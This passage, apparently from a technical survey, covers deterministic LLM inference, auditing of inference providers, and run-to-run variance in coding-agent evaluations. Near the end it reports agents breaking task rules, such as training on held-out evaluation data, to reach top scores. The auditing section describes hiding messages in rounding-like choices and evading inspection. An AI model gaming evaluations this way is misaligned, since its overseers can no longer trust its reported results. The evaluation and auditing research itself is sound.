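The lab solved this by fixing the size of the pieces and letting their number vary. With pieces of 256 tokens, the cuts before the 1,000th token always come after tokens 256, 512 and 768, so its sums always follow the same order. Always using four pieces would not work, because an engine sometimes processes several tokens of a text together. If it processes the 1,000th token alone, the cuts come after tokens 250, 500 and 750. If it processes that token in a group that extends to the 1,200th, they come after tokens 300, 600 and 900.

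DeepSeek's engineers wrote two attention kernels, one that handles a text on a single core and one that spreads it over several, and made both add numbers in the same order. The engine can then switch between them without changing the result.

### What the repairs cost, and a benefit for training

The lab measured how much determinism slowed inference on one GPU with the smaller model Qwen3-8B. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used inference engine, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% more than the standard version. The lab had made little effort to optimise the code, and later engines have reduced the slowdown. Within two weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%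 for another engine.

Identical arithmetic also helped with training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The simplest methods assume that the attempts come from exactly the model the trainer is adjusting. In practice, an inference engine generates the attempts and separate software trains the model. The two add numbers in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text even with the same weights.

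The lab trained a model on maths problems in three ways. Without any correction for the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through. The second run used importance weighting, which scales the influence of each sample by the ratio

(probability according to the trainer) / (probability according to the engine)

and it went smoothly. For the third run, the lab made the engine and trainer agree bit for bit. This run also went smoothly, without needing the correction. The lab tracked the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions p and q are:

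KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

It is zero when the two are identical. In the run with importance weighting it stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes, and in the third run it was exactly zero throughout.

One run of each kind is weak evidence, and importance weighting also prevented the collapse. But *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same pattern with its own engine. Training remained stable when the probabilities matched exactly and collapsed with the standard engine. A developer who trains agents this way therefore has a reason to want deterministic inference, even if the finished agent will run at an ordinary temperature.

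### Different machines, different answers

The lab's kernels remove the effect of batch size, but other settings affect rounding too. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero in 12 setups, combining two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They also compared BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps slightly more digits than BF16.

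The table shows how much the results varied across the 12 setups on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school maths contest. The reasoning model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of thought, and the ordinary model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Model | Number format | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of answer length | Problems with differing answers |
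|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | BF16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 100% |
| Reasoning | FP16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens | 100% |
| Reasoning | FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Ordinary | BF16 | 1.71 points | 211 tokens | 100% |
| Ordinary | FP16 | 0 | 48 tokens | 73% |
| Ordinary | FP32 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

The 9% and the 9,000 tokens that Yuan and colleagues found are standard deviations, so the extremes are further apart than these figures, which people often misquote as the largest differences. In the six setups with A100s, the reasoning model's BF16 score ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%, or from 11 to 16 problems solved.

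Some of this swing comes from the contest's small size, since a single problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was only about one point, although nearly every answer differed somewhere in its wording. A change in the text often leaves the final answer the same, so counting an agent's different texts can greatly overstate how often its plans differ in a way that matters.

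Unlike batch-invariant kernels, FP32 still lets the order of addition change, but it makes the rounding errors so much smaller that they rarely flip a near-tie. Even so, on a set of hard programming problems, 24% of the reasoning model's answers differed between setups in FP32. FP32 also takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and was about as stable in their tests.

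Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results regardless of server load, but only with the same software on the same type of GPU. Results can still change from one GPU architecture to another, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). A team that moves its agent to newer hardware may therefore get different plans for some of the same requests, even if each machine is consistent on its own.

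### Repeatable mistakes and seeded draws

In FP32, the reasoning model scored 43.3% on the contest in all 12 setups. It gave the same answers every time, solving 13 problems and failing 17. Its BF16 scores on the A100s averaged 45.6%. The extra precision made the score repeatable but didn't improve it, and an agent that reads "$1,000 of Acme" as 1,000 shares could repeat that mistake just as reliably.

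Temperature zero may even have made the model worse. When Yuan and colleagues sampled from it at a temperature of 0.7, with 64 attempts per problem, its average score was between 53% and 56% in every setup they tried, about ten points higher than the repeatable score. One small model and 30 problems can't establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that choosing the highest-scoring token at each step produces the best plan.

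An agent can also be repeatable at temperatures above zero. Batch-invariant kernels alone leave the sampler's draws random, so at a temperature of 1 the shop's agent would still look up the order in only 63.7% of runs. If the engine also uses a fixed seed, the draws repeat and a prompt always gets the same answer, though changing the seed can change that answer. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* both describe using batch-invariant kernels with a fixed seed. SGLang's deterministic mode uses seed 42 unless the user supplies another.

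A seed is not enough without the repaired kernels. It fixes the random number, but rounding can still move the boundary between two tokens' ranges of probability, say by 0.001. The choice changes only if the number falls in the narrow strip between the old boundary and the new one, which happens once in 1,000 draws. But if the same thing can happen at each of 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one change is

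1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

OpenAI promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs" when it introduced a seed setting for developers. Image generators have the same problem. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six of them and found that exact repeats gave identical pictures, but running the same prompt and seed in a batch usually changed the picture. The new picture was usually just as good, though some pictures containing digits came out visibly worse.

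*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that a single repeatable output hides how often a model would fail, and that engineers should aim to keep the frequencies of different outcomes stable instead of every individual output. The first point is right, because 1,000 identical answers about Feynman contain no more information about the model than one. But it applies only to testing at temperature zero or with a single seed. Batch-invariant kernels require neither, so a tester can send the Acme request with 1,000 different seeds and count the bad orders. If there are 20, she can estimate the error rate at 2%, and she has 20 seeds that will each reproduce a bad order on the same hardware and software. An engineer can then study those orders as often as necessary, but the next customer's request may come with a seed that nobody has tried.

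## An inference engine proved deterministic, and the cost of such engines

A thousand identical answers are good evidence that an inference engine is deterministic, but not proof, because the next request may arrive under conditions the test did not include. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore defined exactly what a deterministic engine must do, built an engine of the same name, and proved that it meets the definition.

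### The definition

The definition starts from a fixed configuration W, which comprises the model's weights, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. Whenever the engine produces a token for a request, it yields a pair (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the logits, bit for bit, and y is the token. For a run T of the engine, view_r(T) is the list of pairs that belong to request r, in order. The list leaves out when the engine produced each pair and which other requests it was serving at the time. The engine is deterministic if the following holds for all runs T₁ and T₂ under W, and all requests r₁ and r₂ that have just arrived in them:

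if prompt(r₁) = prompt(r₂) and sampler(r₁) = sampler(r₂), then view_{r₁}(T₁) ⊑ view_{r₂}(T₂) or view_{r₂}(T₂) ⊑ view_{r₁}(T₁)

Here ⊑ means "is a beginning of", and sampler(r) is the request's initial sampler state, including its seed. If one run stops after 40 tokens and the other after 200, the first 40 pairs must be identical.

The two runs may start from any state the engine can reach, with any other requests present and anything in its cache, so the definition covers every choice the engine might make without listing them. Besides batch size, which affects rounding, three things commonly vary. The engine may process a long prompt all at once or in pieces. It may process a token during prefill, when it reads many tokens at once, or during decode, when it usually generates one at a time. And it may reuse cached results for earlier tokens or recompute them.

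Agents run into the last two all the time. Suppose the model writes a tool call to look up order A173. In the next round, that tool call is part of the model's input. The engine can reuse the results it cached while generating the call, but if it has deleted them to free memory for other customers' requests, it has to process the call again. Unless both methods give the same bits, the agent's next plan can depend on how much memory those other requests needed.

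### Why batch invariance was not enough

Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on one GPU. They ran each engine with two attention programs, FlashAttention 3 and one written in Triton, a language for GPU kernels. In each comparison, the engine processed the same text in two ways, and the two sets of next-token logits had to match bit for bit.

With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons with either attention program, and so did SGLang's with FlashAttention 3. With the Triton attention program, SGLang's mode matched in all 296 comparisons between batches and all 90 between ways of dividing the prompt, but in only 3 of 384 between prefill and decode and 13 of 14 with a reused cache. It was batch-invariant in these tests but not deterministic, because it uses different numerical algorithms for prefill and decode.

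With Gemma3-4B, all four combinations had mismatches of every kind:

| Deterministic mode | Different batches (of 296) | Prompt in pieces (of 90) | Prefill or decode (of 384) | Reused cache (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

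The mismatches arise partly because some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether to hide older tokens, and this affects how it divides its sums. One customer's long document can therefore change the rounding in another customer's short request. Qin and colleagues traced only some of the mismatches to a cause.

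They add that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. LMSYS had tested SGLang's deterministic mode by counting how many different texts it produced, and two runs can produce the same text even though their logits differ slightly. Someone chatting with the model wouldn't notice such a difference, but it matters to people who compare logits, and it can change the text when two tokens are nearly tied.

### How the proof works

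The proof has one layer for the engine's bookkeeping and another for the arithmetic on the GPU.

In the upper layer, each kernel is simply some fixed function of a single request's input. Let Forward(W, h) be the logits that these functions give for a text h when the cache is empty. Qin and colleagues prove that whenever the engine produces a token for a request whose text so far is h,

logits = Forward(W, h)

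The main step of the proof is to show that every value in the cache equals what the engine would compute afresh from the same text. This invariant holds at the start because the cache is empty. Before Vosti reuses stored values, it compares the actual tokens and not just a hash of them, so it never mixes up two texts. It writes new values only where no other request reads. Each step therefore preserves the invariant. Two requests with the same prompt then get the same logits, and because their samplers are in the same state, they get the same token. Their texts are still equal, so the same argument applies to the next token.

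The lower layer justifies treating a kernel as a function of one request's input. An analyser compares two calls of the same kernel, such as one with the request alone and one with many others alongside it, and shows that both perform the same operations on the request's numbers in the same order. Attention is harder, because a call that handles more tokens may also loop over later blocks that the request is not allowed to see. Vosti's kernel leaves the running totals bit-for-bit unchanged in those blocks, so the extra steps don't affect the result.

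The proof assumes that the Triton compiler and the GPU work as expected, that the analyser translates the kernels correctly, and that the two layers fit together. It also assumes that the numbers in the attention step are finite, which the engine does not check while running. Tests on a real GPU provide some evidence for these assumptions. Vosti went through the same 784 comparisons with each of seven Llama and Gemma models, and all 5,488 pairs matched.

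The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and its proof about 65,000, though a computer can check the proof in under a minute. So far Vosti runs on a single GPU. It also doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. According to Cankaya, most leading models are of this type.

Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In a simulated agent workload with four simultaneous sessions of six turns each, it finished 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast. But it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both engines. It also processes prompts more slowly than either engine. This hardly mattered in the simulation, where generating text took more than 90% of the time, but it would noticeably slow an agent that reads long documents and writes short tool calls.

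### What the definition leaves out

This definition only restricts outputs that both runs produce. It doesn't require the engine to start on a request, make progress or finish. An engine that accepts every request and never answers is therefore deterministic, since an empty list is a beginning of every list. Vosti refuses to run a kernel in a configuration outside the verified set, whereas another engine might try a different configuration. A shop's customer could wait for a refund that never comes, with no breach of the guarantee.

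The definition doesn't require correct output either. Qin and colleagues give the example of an engine that sets all logits to zero and always returns token zero, which is deterministic but useless. The equation logits = Forward(W, h) doesn't rule out incorrect output, because Forward consists of the engine's own kernels. If one of them left out a term of the attention formula, Forward would leave it out too, and the proof would still hold.

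A proof of correctness would need an independent description of what the model should compute. Even such a proof would show only that the engine runs the model faithfully, so the model's plans could still contain mistakes.

The guarantee also applies only within a single configuration. If a provider installs a new compiler or moves to another type of GPU, W changes, and the definition no longer requires the new answers to match the old ones. An upgrade could change the answer to every request without violating determinism.

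### Cheaper ways to get the same bits

Batch-invariant kernels are slow partly because they can't adapt to the amount of work, and they slow every request in the batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measures this slowdown in SGLang. With eleven ordinary requests, the engine produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Across larger workloads, the deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%.

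Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the engine's ordinary fast kernels and checks them afterwards. After the engine has generated, for example, 32 tokens, LLM-42 recomputes them together in a batch of fixed shape, so the recomputation always rounds in the same way. If all the tokens match, the engine releases them to the user. If the tenth differs, the engine keeps the first nine, takes the recomputed tenth, discards the rest and continues from there. Each check yields at least one final token, so the engine always makes progress.

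This works well because rounding rarely changes a token. When every request needed a deterministic answer, the engine redid 11% of the tokens in the worst of eight workloads and less than 3% in the others. Users can also choose which requests to check. When 2% of requests needed deterministic answers, the median response took 2.21 seconds, compared with 2.15 in SGLang's ordinary mode and 4.64 in its deterministic mode.

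*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes the shape of the batch from the start. One version of the method places each prompt in a row of fixed width and always uses the same number of rows. A prompt of 180 tokens might go into a row of 192, with padding in the other 12 places. The neighbouring prompts can then change without affecting how the kernels divide their sums. With batches of four, this took 5% to 7% more time than ordinary vLLM, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant mode took more than twice as long. But padding wastes computation when prompt lengths vary a lot, and it made an engine 43.5% slower on one realistic group of prompts. BlockLock doesn't guarantee the same answer at a different batch size.

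Both methods depend on kernels that always give the same result for the same input and batch shape. Qi and colleagues found that a standard attention kernel for the H100 GPU does not. Repeated runs produced different texts even with a single request in the batch and temperature zero. At one point a logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens. The variation disappeared when they switched that kernel off.

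Detent, from Xin and colleagues, builds on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. But the engine picks a kernel and its settings based on the batch, and two such kernels can round the same sum differently. Detent represents the selection procedure as a graph and finds the smallest set of values to fix so that no path leads from the batch to a choice of kernel or settings. For attention in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the graph has 8,076 values, and fixing three of them is enough. Detent then tries different constants for these values on sample traffic and keeps the fastest.

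Models served this way took 4% to 17% longer per token than with ordinary settings, while the engines' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The highest ratios came from overloaded servers. In two tests where each engine got only as much work as it could handle, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

The constants suit only a particular kind of traffic. In one case, constants tuned for short chats made the engine 4.17 times slower on long documents. Changing the constants can also change the answers, so an engineer who wants to reproduce an earlier plan needs the constants that were used to generate it.

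| Engine or mode | What stays fixed | Cost compared with an ordinary engine | A restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | One cautious kernel per operation | More than double the time, in Qi and colleagues' tests | Slows every request |
| LLM-42 | Batch shape during the check | 3% more time with 2% of requests deterministic | Cannot reuse the cache between turns |
| BlockLock | Number and width of rows | 5–7% more time in vLLM | Holds for one batch size |
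| Detent | Values that kernel selection reads | 4–17% more time per token | Needs tuning to the traffic |
| Vosti | All kernels and their settings | Slower, by an amount that depends on the model | Runs on one GPU |

These overheads were measured on different models, machines and software versions, so they can't be ranked reliably. Xin and colleagues did compare Detent directly with their own adaptation of LLM-42. LLM-42's median response took at least 15% longer than Detent's, even when only 2% of LLM-42's requests were deterministic and all of Detent's were. But when both processed a fixed set of long documents, LLM-42 was up to 2.6% faster as long as no more than a fifth of its requests were deterministic. For agents, cache reuse may matter more than either result, because each turn repeats the whole conversation so far.

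Keeping kernels batch-invariant as models and hardware change also takes work. AI agents now write some of these kernels, usually with instructions to make them correct and fast. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 83 agent-written kernels for which batch invariance was a meaningful requirement and found that 19 violated it. When they added automatic checks to the agents' workflow, the share of new kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept most of their speed.

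### Who needs identical bits

Changes in the batch rarely alter an agent's plan. Qi and colleagues sent a model 188 requests that each required a tool call, and a different batch shape changed the call in two of them. Preventing such changes is easy to justify if it takes 5% more time, but harder if it doubles the bill, especially since the repeatable call may be the worse of the two.

People who evaluate models have a stronger reason to want determinism, at least if they look at individual answers. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. With ordinary SGLang, the final answer to 33 problems changed with the load, but overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Any of the three runs would be good enough for measuring average accuracy, but a developer who changes the prompt and sees 20 problems flip from right to wrong can't tell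 how many flipped because the server was busier.

In reinforcement learning, the trainer and a deterministic engine can compute identical probabilities. Xin and colleagues achieved this with only a 3% increase in the time per token when generating attempts. They also found that in SGLang's deterministic mode, an answer generated with a fixed seed changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used certain other sampling settings, such as temperature zero. Even if the logits are repeatable, the answer can change when the sampler depends on other requests in the batch.

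### Checking a provider by running the request again

A customer who pays for a large model can't easily tell whether the provider uses it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that a provider can save money by substituting something cheaper, and that nobody can detect this from the text if the provider does it rarely enough. With a deterministic engine, an auditor can run the declared model on the same request and compare the answers byte for byte.

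*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a hosted service built around this idea, which developers can call the same way they call OpenAI's. Each request specifies the software package, GPU type, driver version, sampling settings and seed. The operator runs it, signs a receipt with fingerprints of the request and the answer, and publishes the encrypted data. Anyone can dispute the answer within a fixed period. A group of verifiers then reruns the request on protected hardware, and if their answer differs, the operator loses a deposit.

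In tests on two H100 machines, all 10,000 runs matched. No runs matched between an H100 and an older A100, so verifiers need the same type of GPU as the operator. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the team turned on error correction. The large commercial services mentioned earlier promise only that answers will be mostly consistent, which isn't enough for this kind of test because an honest provider would sometimes fail it.

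The deposit is meant to make cheating unprofitable. If a false answer saves the operator G, detection costs it S, and the probability of a check is π, the expected gain is

(1 − π)G − πS

This is negative when π is greater than G / (G + S). With a saving of $100 and a deposit of $10,000, checking 1% of answers is enough. Alves and colleagues recommend the service for trading agents, among others. If such an agent placed the 1,000-share order, the receipt would help establish that the declared model had proposed it. That could settle who is to blame, but only after the trade had gone through.

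Auditors may not need a special engine. Ordinary inference usually repeats bit for bit if the batch size and the rest of the setup stay the same, so Cankaya, who wants to verify international agreements on AI, proposes that the provider record these details. Only the batch size changes constantly, and it is a single number. The auditor doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs. Its results matched the GPUs' bit for bit on the parts of a small model that he tested.

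Auditors can check a random sample of records. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many requests the provider serves in total.

Batch invariance can make it harder to detect a provider secretly running extra requests alongside the declared ones. With ordinary kernels, the larger batch can change the rounding, so the recorded batch size no longer reproduces the answer. Batch-invariant kernels remove this evidence. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement might require kernels that are *not* invariant to whatever the inspectors want to monitor.

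Other researchers have designed checks that tolerate rounding differences. *DiFR* (2025) sends a provider requests at temperature zero and replays them on a trusted copy of the model, which already works for models with public weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) calls exact reproduction infeasible and instead measures how far the provider's numbers differ from those the declared model produces at full precision. However, Vosti, Detent and Cankaya's experiments show that exact reproduction is feasible when the auditor knows the configuration. Tolerating differences also leaves some room for cheating, because a provider could hide messages in choices that seem to result from rounding. Cankaya warns of this and says that statistical checks can limit such messages but not eliminate them.

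The greater obstacle to rerunning requests is that the auditor needs the weights, which companies with closed models keep secret. *FlashProve-Next* aims to remove that need with a mathematical proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer. The proof would show that the computation matched the declared model to within rounding error, without revealing the weights or the number of layers.

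## Coding agents run ten times on each task

A coding agent may call its model dozens of times in one task, and each call builds on the results of earlier ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much such an agent's results vary between runs with the same setup.

The study used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and has to fix the problem, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. The study combined three models with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around the model that assembles its prompts and carries out its tool calls, so it includes the executor. One scaffold, nano-agent, is a minimal program that the researchers wrote, and the other, R2E-Gym, has more features. Each of the six combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times at the model's recommended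 temperature and ten times at temperature zero, producing 60,000 trajectories.

### The spread of scores

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs in brackets.

| Model (recommended temperature) | Scaffold | At the recommended temperature | At temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
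| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. For example, DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent scored from 28.8% to 32.4% at its recommended temperature. Someone who ran it only once could have reported either figure.

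The standard deviation was no lower at temperature zero for any of the six combinations, and it was higher for four. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that determinism is not achievable in practice. That is true of ordinary inference engines, but Thinking Machines Lab, which they cite, had already obtained identical answers with repaired kernels.

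A small change in the number of tasks solved can hide larger changes in which tasks are solved. In one setting of *ReFold* (2026), a paper on shortening agents' conversation histories, an agent solved 37 of 50 tasks in its first run at temperature zero and 39 in its second, losing three tasks and gaining five. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests web-development agents, found that 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs, also at temperature zero.

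Suppose a developer changes the prompt and wants to know whether the agent has improved. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the improvement to detect, each version needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

runs for an 80% chance of finding a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With the study's median σ of 1.5 points, this means nine runs of each version for an improvement of two points, and 36 for one point. A rise from 31% to 33% in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the new prompt is better.

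### How one token changes the rest of the run

To find where two runs part, Bjarnason and colleagues line up their trajectories token by token. If t_k^i is the k-th token of run i after the shared prompt, the first-token divergence of runs i and j is

τ_div(i, j) = min{k : t_k^i ≠ t_k^j}

For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median split between runs came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it came at token 9 and token 32, respectively. Temperature zero delays the split by a sentence or two, but nearly all of the run still comes after it, which may explain why the scores vary just as much.

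One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to let programmers loop directly over a Paginator, the object that divides a long list into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

In the first run, the agent then searched only the file it predicted was the right one, while in the second it searched the whole directory. The two commands returned different text, which became part of the model's next input. In the first run, the agent edited the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, causing a syntax error. In the second, it examined the surrounding code more carefully and solved the task.

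The search tool and the editor worked correctly in both runs. An executor that rejected any edit leaving invalid Python would have caught this mistake, but making the executor deterministic would not have.

Two runs aren't enough to show that token 94 caused the failure. The first run might have recovered, and the second might have failed later for some other reason. Testing this would require restarting the agent many times from each version of the sentence and comparing the success rates. Many early differences probably don't matter, since agents often reach the same result by different routes.

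An early mistake can affect everything after it, though. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to enter a company called Arcturus Digital as a customer in an accounting program. The way it filled in the form made the program create a person, Elena Vasquez, with the company only as an added detail. The agent then attached invoices, a payment and other records to her account. Fifty-two steps later, it saw the expected balance of $55,000 and concluded that it was done. It lost 10 of the task's 33 points because of the mistake, although the accounting program had recorded exactly what the agent entered.

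### Solving a task once or every time

Two measures describe how an agent does over several attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose an agent attempts each of N tasks m times and solves task i in c_i of them. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

pass@k = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

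pass^k = (1/N) Σ_i C(c_i, k) / C(m, k)

Suppose two agents attempt each of two tasks ten times. Agent A solves each task in five of its ten attempts, while Agent B always solves the first task and never the second. Both have an average success rate, or pass@1, of 50%. Ten attempts form 45 possible pairs. For each of A's tasks, both attempts succeed in 10 pairs, both fail in 10, and only one succeeds in the other 25. A's pass@2, the share of pairs with at least one success, is therefore 35/45, or 78%. Its pass^2, the share in which both attempts succeed, is 10/45, or 22%. For B, both measures average 50% across the two tasks.

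DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. A perfectly consistent agent would score 34.4% on all three. The real agent falls between these extremes, having solved about 37% of the tasks in some but not all of five attempts. Devstral-2 on nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

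Retrying helped most for Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym at temperature zero, where pass@5 was 24.9 points higher than pass@1. Many people would expect runs at temperature zero to be deterministic.

pass@k measures what a user gains from retrying only if the user can recognise a good result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this with a single task, in which agents improved a program that predicts late flights. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. It typically varied more between runs of one combination, with a standard deviation of 0.0107, than between the averages of the six, which spanned 0.0095. Keeping the best rule-abiding program from three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081.

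Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Picking ten runs at random and keeping the highest scorer would select one of those seven about 20% of the time. Retrying can therefore make a bad outcome more likely unless a check removes the rule-breaking runs before scores are compared.

### What temperature zero cost

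When the temperature went from 1.0 to zero, DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell by about a third on nano-agent, from 31.4% to 20.4%, and by nearly half on R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues take this as a sign that random exploration helps the model solve problems, but they didn't test why.

The change even reversed the ranking of two models. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training in programming, beat the original on R2E-Gym by more than ten points at the recommended temperatures but scored about three points lower at temperature zero. A developer who compared the two at zero, hoping for a fairer test, would have picked the model that does worse in normal use.

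Devstral-2's scores hardly changed at temperature zero on either scaffold. Its recommended temperature is only 0.2, so going to zero was a much smaller change. Temperature zero evidently lowers scores more for some models than for others, and it did not make the benchmark score more repeatable in any of these cases.

### Hard tasks and inconsistent agents

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use a measure from psychology and medicine, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), to describe consistency:

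ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The between-task variance σ_b² measures how much the average result differs from task to task, and the within-task variance σ_w² measures how much the result differs between attempts at the same task. The ICC is 1 if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, and 0 if every task has the same chance of success.

GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, made 64 attempts at each of 165 questions from GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty. The within-task variances in the table follow from the paper's other figures.

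| Level | Model | Accuracy | σ_b² | σ_w² | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

Judging by the figures in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper, GPT-5 is less consistent than GPT-4o on level 3, although they interpret its higher ICC there as a sign of greater consistency. When answers are either right or wrong, the chance that two attempts at a question give different results is about twice the within-task variance. On level 3 this is roughly 9% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o was consistent mainly because it nearly always failed. GPT-5's ICC is higher because it could solve some questions and not others, which raised the between-task variance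 even more than the within-task variance.

A high ICC therefore means that one attempt is a good guide to which tasks in the set an agent can solve, but the agent may still change its answer often. Besides the model's choices, the within-task variance includes the effects of live web searches, grading by another model, and a two-minute limit after which attempts counted as wrong.

The same split helps with planning an evaluation. With n tasks and T attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

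σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

For a fixed number of runs nT, increasing n shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Someone who only wants the average should therefore try as many different tasks as possible before repeating any, but running each task once won't show how consistent the agent is.

### Results for newer models

After the study, in February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-Bench-Verified. It had found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, and evidence that models had memorised solutions. Faulty tests could also affect the measured variation, since a test that rejects some valid repairs can pass one correct run and fail another.

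*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 new programming tasks in October 2026. Practising engineers wrote the tasks and their graders, which award partial credit. The table shows the four highest-scoring models.

| Model | Average score | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times | Average standard deviation within a task |
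|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 47 | 9 | 13.6 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 36 | 15 | 7.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 25 | 1 | 16.9 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 9 | 1 | 11.0 points |

The difference between the top two averages is not statistically significant. Claude Opus 5.5 is the better choice for a user who can check several attempts and keep a good one, while GPT-6 Astra is better for a user who has to rely on the first attempt.

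Of the seven models, Claude Fable 5.1 varied the most between runs of the same task but had the most stable overall score, with a 95% run-to-run interval of ±0.4 points. This happened because its good and bad runs cancelled out over 100 tasks. So a stable benchmark score is no evidence that an agent will handle a particular request the same way twice.

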